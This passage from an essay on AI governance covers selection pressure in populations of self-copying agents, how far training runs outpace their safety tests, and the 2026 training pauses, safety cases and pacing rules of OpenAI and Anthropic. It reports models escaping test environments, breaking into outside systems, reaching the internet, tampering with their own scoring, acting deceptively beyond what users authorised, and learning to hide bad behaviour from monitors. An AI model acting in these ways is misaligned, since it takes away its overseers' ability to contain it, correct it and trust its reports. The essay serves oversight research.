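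Selection can cause a similar failure even if no agent's behaviour changes. Suppose 99 percent of agents create an unauthorised copy 0.1 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent do so 5 percent of the time. The average is about 0.15 percent, well below a hypothetical safety limit of 1 percent. If the riskier agents multiply 20 percent faster per generation, the average exceeds the limit after 18 generations.

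These results depend on each model's assumptions, and Cadotte says that applying them to a real deployment requires evidence about how its agents reproduce and how well its controls work. The results still give regulators more specific things to measure than the safety of a single agent, such as how many copies the authorised population makes, how often copying goes wrong, and which variants are becoming common.

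### Proposals to control copying

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of intervention. The first is to control replication, for instance by requiring a person to approve any new deployment. The second is to treat model variants as genetic material, so that developers record where adapters and merges came from and review them before use. The third is to change the selection criteria so that they no longer reward deception or loss of control. They suggest doing this through regular deception tests, audits and staged releases.

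In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but hard to enforce without something to measure. They want assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and to look for five properties.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that maintain its clients' websites.

| Property | In this company |
|---|---|
| Copying without a person | An agent can start helper copies for a large job |
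| Lasting inheritance | Copies load their parent's notes and scripts |
| Variation | Agents rewrite their notes and scripts after each job |
| Selection | Software sends more work to versions that clients rate highly |
| Access to the outside world | Each agent has a browser, a command line and a cloud account |

The system has all five, although nobody at the company set out to evolve anything. It is still a breeder setting, because the company wrote the rating rule and can stop paying for the computers. But a version that starts more helpers may finish sooner, earn better ratings and receive more work. The company would then be unintentionally selecting for readiness to copy.

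Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. They would also allow release only if agents cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, every variant carries a signature that the developer can revoke, and the developer runs shutdown tests planned in advance.

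The company could meet some of these conditions easily. A cap on the number of helpers and a fixed cloud budget would limit copying whatever the agents wrote in their notes. Reviewing what the agents inherit would take much more work. If each agent revises its notes twenty times a day, there would be 4,000 revisions a day, and reading them at one minute each would take 67 hours. The company could instead erase the notes after every job, but then the agents would lose most of what they had learned about each website.

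Selection, the fourth property, is even harder to regulate, because nearly every commercial product faces it if customers can choose between versions. The checklist therefore needs some measure of degree, but Rana and Singh don't say how much copying or inheritance is too much. An agent can also pick up a method from a public web page that another company's agent wrote, and neither company's lineage record would show the connection.

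Signatures and approvals work only where someone can refuse to run an unsigned agent. Cloud providers could do that on the computers they rent out, and they could also notice an account that suddenly starts thousands of copies. They can't do either when a person downloads an open model and runs it at home, and that person may need only a small code change to remove the signature check.

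## Testing and pausing fast-improving training runs

Home users of open models are hard to police, but a few companies control the computers used to train the most capable AI systems. Those companies can stop a training run at any time, but they need a reason to, which tests should provide. If capability can jump, the system may already be much more capable than it was when last tested.

### The assumption of continuous progress

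Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that general ability won't make large jumps while the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. The plan calls this assumption approximate continuity and relies on the observation that AI progress doesn't appear to have been that discontinuous. The steady rise of Epoch's index supports the assumption, though it is only indirect evidence about selection on whole populations.

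Approximate continuity doesn't limit how fast AI systems can improve. Shah and colleagues think AI systems might automate research, which would produce better AI systems and still faster research, leaving people very little time to notice problems. If each nightly generation in the imagined laboratory is 5 percent better than the last, ability more than quadruples in thirty nights, though no single step is large. The assumption allows for this, but not for a change as abrupt as the one in Lenski's citrate eaters.

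DeepMind's plan depends on continuous progress. If there are no sudden jumps in ability, researchers can test safety methods on current systems and find mistakes as ability grows, and they only have to prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. For example, to guard against misuse, they choose a dangerous level of ability, link it to a score on a test, forecast when models will reach it, and get safeguards ready by then. Before models reach that score, researchers can argue that a model is safe because it can't do severe harm.

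Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. The argument from inability would no longer hold, because its evidence would come from a weaker model. Access controls and monitoring might still help, since they treat the AI as an untrusted insider and should limit the damage even if training has given it the wrong goals. But supervision gets harder as the capability gap between supervisor and system widens. The plan is to narrow that gap by having AI systems help supervise, and after a sudden jump the only trustworthy helpers would be the weaker systems from before it.

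### How far a run gets ahead of its tests

Suppose a developer saves a copy of a model, spends T days testing the copy, and lets training continue in the meantime. If ability doubles every D days, the running model will be ahead of the tested one by a factor of

2^(T/D)

when the results arrive. For a test that takes 14 days, this gives:

| Ability doubles every | Lead of the running model |
|---|---|
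| 89 days | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | 1.4 times |
| 7 days | 4 times |
| 2 days | 128 times |

The pace in the first row is close to what METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in January 2026 for growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. At that pace, a model that could do tasks that take a person one hour when the test began could do 67-minute tasks by the end. At the pace in the last row, it could do tasks that take a person more than three working weeks. No frontier model has improved nearly that fast for two weeks, so the last row only shows how badly a fixed schedule would fail if one did.

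To keep the lag in the last row as small as in the first, the test would have to take about seven and a half hours. Automatic tests can be that quick, but careful assessments usually take longer. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced a firm conclusion 25 days later, after more automatic tests and after experts had tried to use the model against well-protected software.

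Pausing the run during each test removes the lag but slows development. If the developer stops for 14 days after every doubling, an ability that would have doubled every 89 days doubles every 103 days, which is 16 percent longer. One that would have doubled every 2 days takes 16 days, which is eight times as long. Companies would therefore be most tempted to skip the pause when abilities are improving fastest, which is also when the pause matters most.

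### Rules for a fast run

A developer can limit the lag by testing after a set amount of improvement instead of on set dates. OpenAI's first safety framework did something similar. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, describes tests for dangerous abilities at least once per doubling of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured short intervals because models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something dangerous might emerge within a threefold increase, between two tests.

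Total computing power used would be a poor trigger for testing at the nightly laboratory. If the laboratory uses the same amount every day, a test at each doubling of the total would fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with ever longer gaps between tests. An ability that doubled every two days would grow 256-fold between day 16 and day 32. The trigger has to be a measured gain in ability, which means running quick tests continually to decide when to run the longer ones. The quick tests' scores are noisy, as the coding agents showed, so a sensitive trigger will stop the run for lucky results, and a less sensitive one will miss some real gains.

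The developer also has to keep the tests out of the selection process, which isn't easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem. Astra got a perfect score on a set of hacking problems, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of them in training, so the company built a new set from 20 flaws that had only recently become public. Held-out tests become less reliable as models are exposed to them, so the developer has to keep creating new ones.

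A test can influence selection even if it never enters the fitness function. Suppose a training method always produces deceptive models, and a test catches 90 percent of them. The developer retrains whenever a model fails and releases the first one that passes. If the test's mistakes are independent, a deceptive model has a 65 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. The developer can reduce this risk by looking for the cause of a failure before retraining, though that takes longer.

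Monitors raise the same difficulty during training. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic has a similar concern about training on a model's written reasoning, but found that some of its own runs had accidentally done so.

Limiting the number of generations between reviews keeps the differences small enough to examine. If ability grows 5 percent per generation, it rises 28 percent in five generations and almost doubles in fourteen. If the laboratory reviews its agents for three days after every five nights, it loses more than a third of its generations. The limit also makes mistakes easier to undo. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. It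 could then continue from a saved version that hadn't learned the habit. However, limiting generations doesn't help much if the whole jump happens in one of them.

Finally, before the run starts, the developer should decide what will stop it. One rule might be to stop all copying if the held-out score rises by more than 10 points in a generation, until a separate team has explained the rise. People who have spent months on a run will find it easy to explain away a warning. Anthropic had this trouble with its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise. Automatic monitors flagged some of them as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

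Fixed rules produce false alarms. If a rule has a 1 percent chance per day of stopping a healthy run, a run of 100 days has a 63 percent chance of at least one needless stop. A company may respond by loosening the rule until it rarely stops any run.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, so there is now some evidence about how pauses work in practice.

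| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and Astra showed signs of critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and new security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | A monitor that can block escape attempts as they happen |
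| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models, for 11 days | Security repairs and a ban on internet access during training |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The start of general training for its next model, until at least January | Better security and alignment, if Anthropic is satisfied by then |

OpenAI's August pause was partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reports that smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. It also widened its monitoring, which now uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

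Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. At the end of the month, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some training environments. Most had resumed by then, while others were waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

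The September pause tested how fast OpenAI could react. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Finding out whether it was safe to continue took much longer. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had its own AI agents search the services that still connected its training systems to the outside, and they found weaknesses in almost every one.

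So a company can notice bad behaviour in minutes and stop a run in seconds. But these monitors detect behaviour, such as a model trying to leave its test environment. They wouldn't flag a model that suddenly became much better at planning or persuasion but behaved well. Only the evidence about Astra's hacking ability, one of the two triggers in August, concerned what a model could do. The pauses therefore show that companies can stop a run, but they are weak evidence that anyone would do so because of a jump in general ability.

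Anthropic had paused earlier because of its fitness functions. By spring 2026, it was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring loopholes.

It later ran an experiment to find out what such loopholes can do. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known or likely loopholes, then tested it in simulations. The model tried to break out of its simulated surroundings, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. Training on flawed scores had given the model a quite general habit of doing whatever raised its score. Selection with a flawed fitness function might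 spread this kind of habit through a population faster than general skill.

Testing at the end can miss such habits. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. In late September, however, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go beyond what users had authorised, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests found these problems before release, but only after the training had happened.

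### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to developing AI systems as well as releasing them.

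The proposal asks developers to explain how they will keep training from rewarding bad behaviour, how they will contain the model, and how they will monitor it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the first team has to reply.
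3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If a new fact might undermine the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every run that relies on it.

These measures come close to setting stopping rules in advance. A single veto is harder to override than a vote, and the automatic pause works even when no one is watching. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants to limit how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and not let training go ahead if the model exceeds that limit. That would help with the problem Ofria had, where digital organisms behaved differently in the test environment.

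A jump would expose a gap in the proposal, because a developer writing a case before a run has to predict what the run will produce. Suppose a developer argues that its isolated environment will hold because its best current model has failed to escape in 10,000 attempts. If the new model becomes far more capable in the third week, those attempts are evidence about a different system. OpenAI partly deals with this by proposing to attack its defences repeatedly with versions of the model saved during training. The developer could also specify the highest level of ability the case covers. Exceeding that level would then count as a new fact and stop the run.

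OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work toward, since each increase in ability can bring surprises that aviation and nuclear power don't face. thezvi thinks the proposal would greatly improve current practice but wouldn't be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That seems sensible for a fast-improving run, because failed attempts may be the only early sign that a model is close to succeeding.

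By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company accepts that these reviews slow its releases.

### Which rules apply before release?

Most formal rules were written with a model's release in mind, but a jump in capability during training could do harm before release. OpenAI employees, for example, give models they use internally access to company code and messages. The table compares some of the main rules.

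| Rule | When it applies | Would it catch a jump during training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Before release | No, though it could still prevent release |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | During development | Yes, if the jump shows up in an ability that OpenAI tracks |
| OpenAI's safety case for training | Before a frontier run starts or continues | Only if the case limits the ability it covers |
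| Anthropic's waiting period | For 14 days after training | No, but it delays using the new model to build the next |
| EU model reports, as OpenAI applies them | Mostly after release | Probably not |

The Critical threshold comes closest. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. Astra reached this threshold. But the threshold covers only three kinds of ability, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A jump in general ability would probably show up in at least one of these, because a system that got much better at everything would also be better at hacking and AI research. But a jump in the ability to work independently for long periods might not show up. OpenAI put that ability in a second group that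 it was still learning to measure, along with self-replication, which evolution in an ecosystem setting would require. The company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, under its newest rules, Anthropic assesses whether an important new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. This check is useful because a new algorithm is a likely source of a jump in capability, but it works only if someone recognises the algorithm as important.

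The waiting period addresses the feedback loop between one model and the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as a first step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends 60 to 90 days in general, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

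Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The right length depends on how long the tests take. Fourteen days would have been too short for OpenAI's 25-day assessment of Astra, which covered only one kind of ability.

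The EU rules leave the longest gaps between reviews. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. If ability doubles every 89 days, it grows about fourfold in that time. Developers must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, regardless of the schedule. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this process to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

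New laws proposed by Amodei would require companies to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. An assessment at the start of training would come before any jump in capability, so later checks would matter more. Amodei favours capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gives no numbers.

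OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the main measure for such thresholds, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that to pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.
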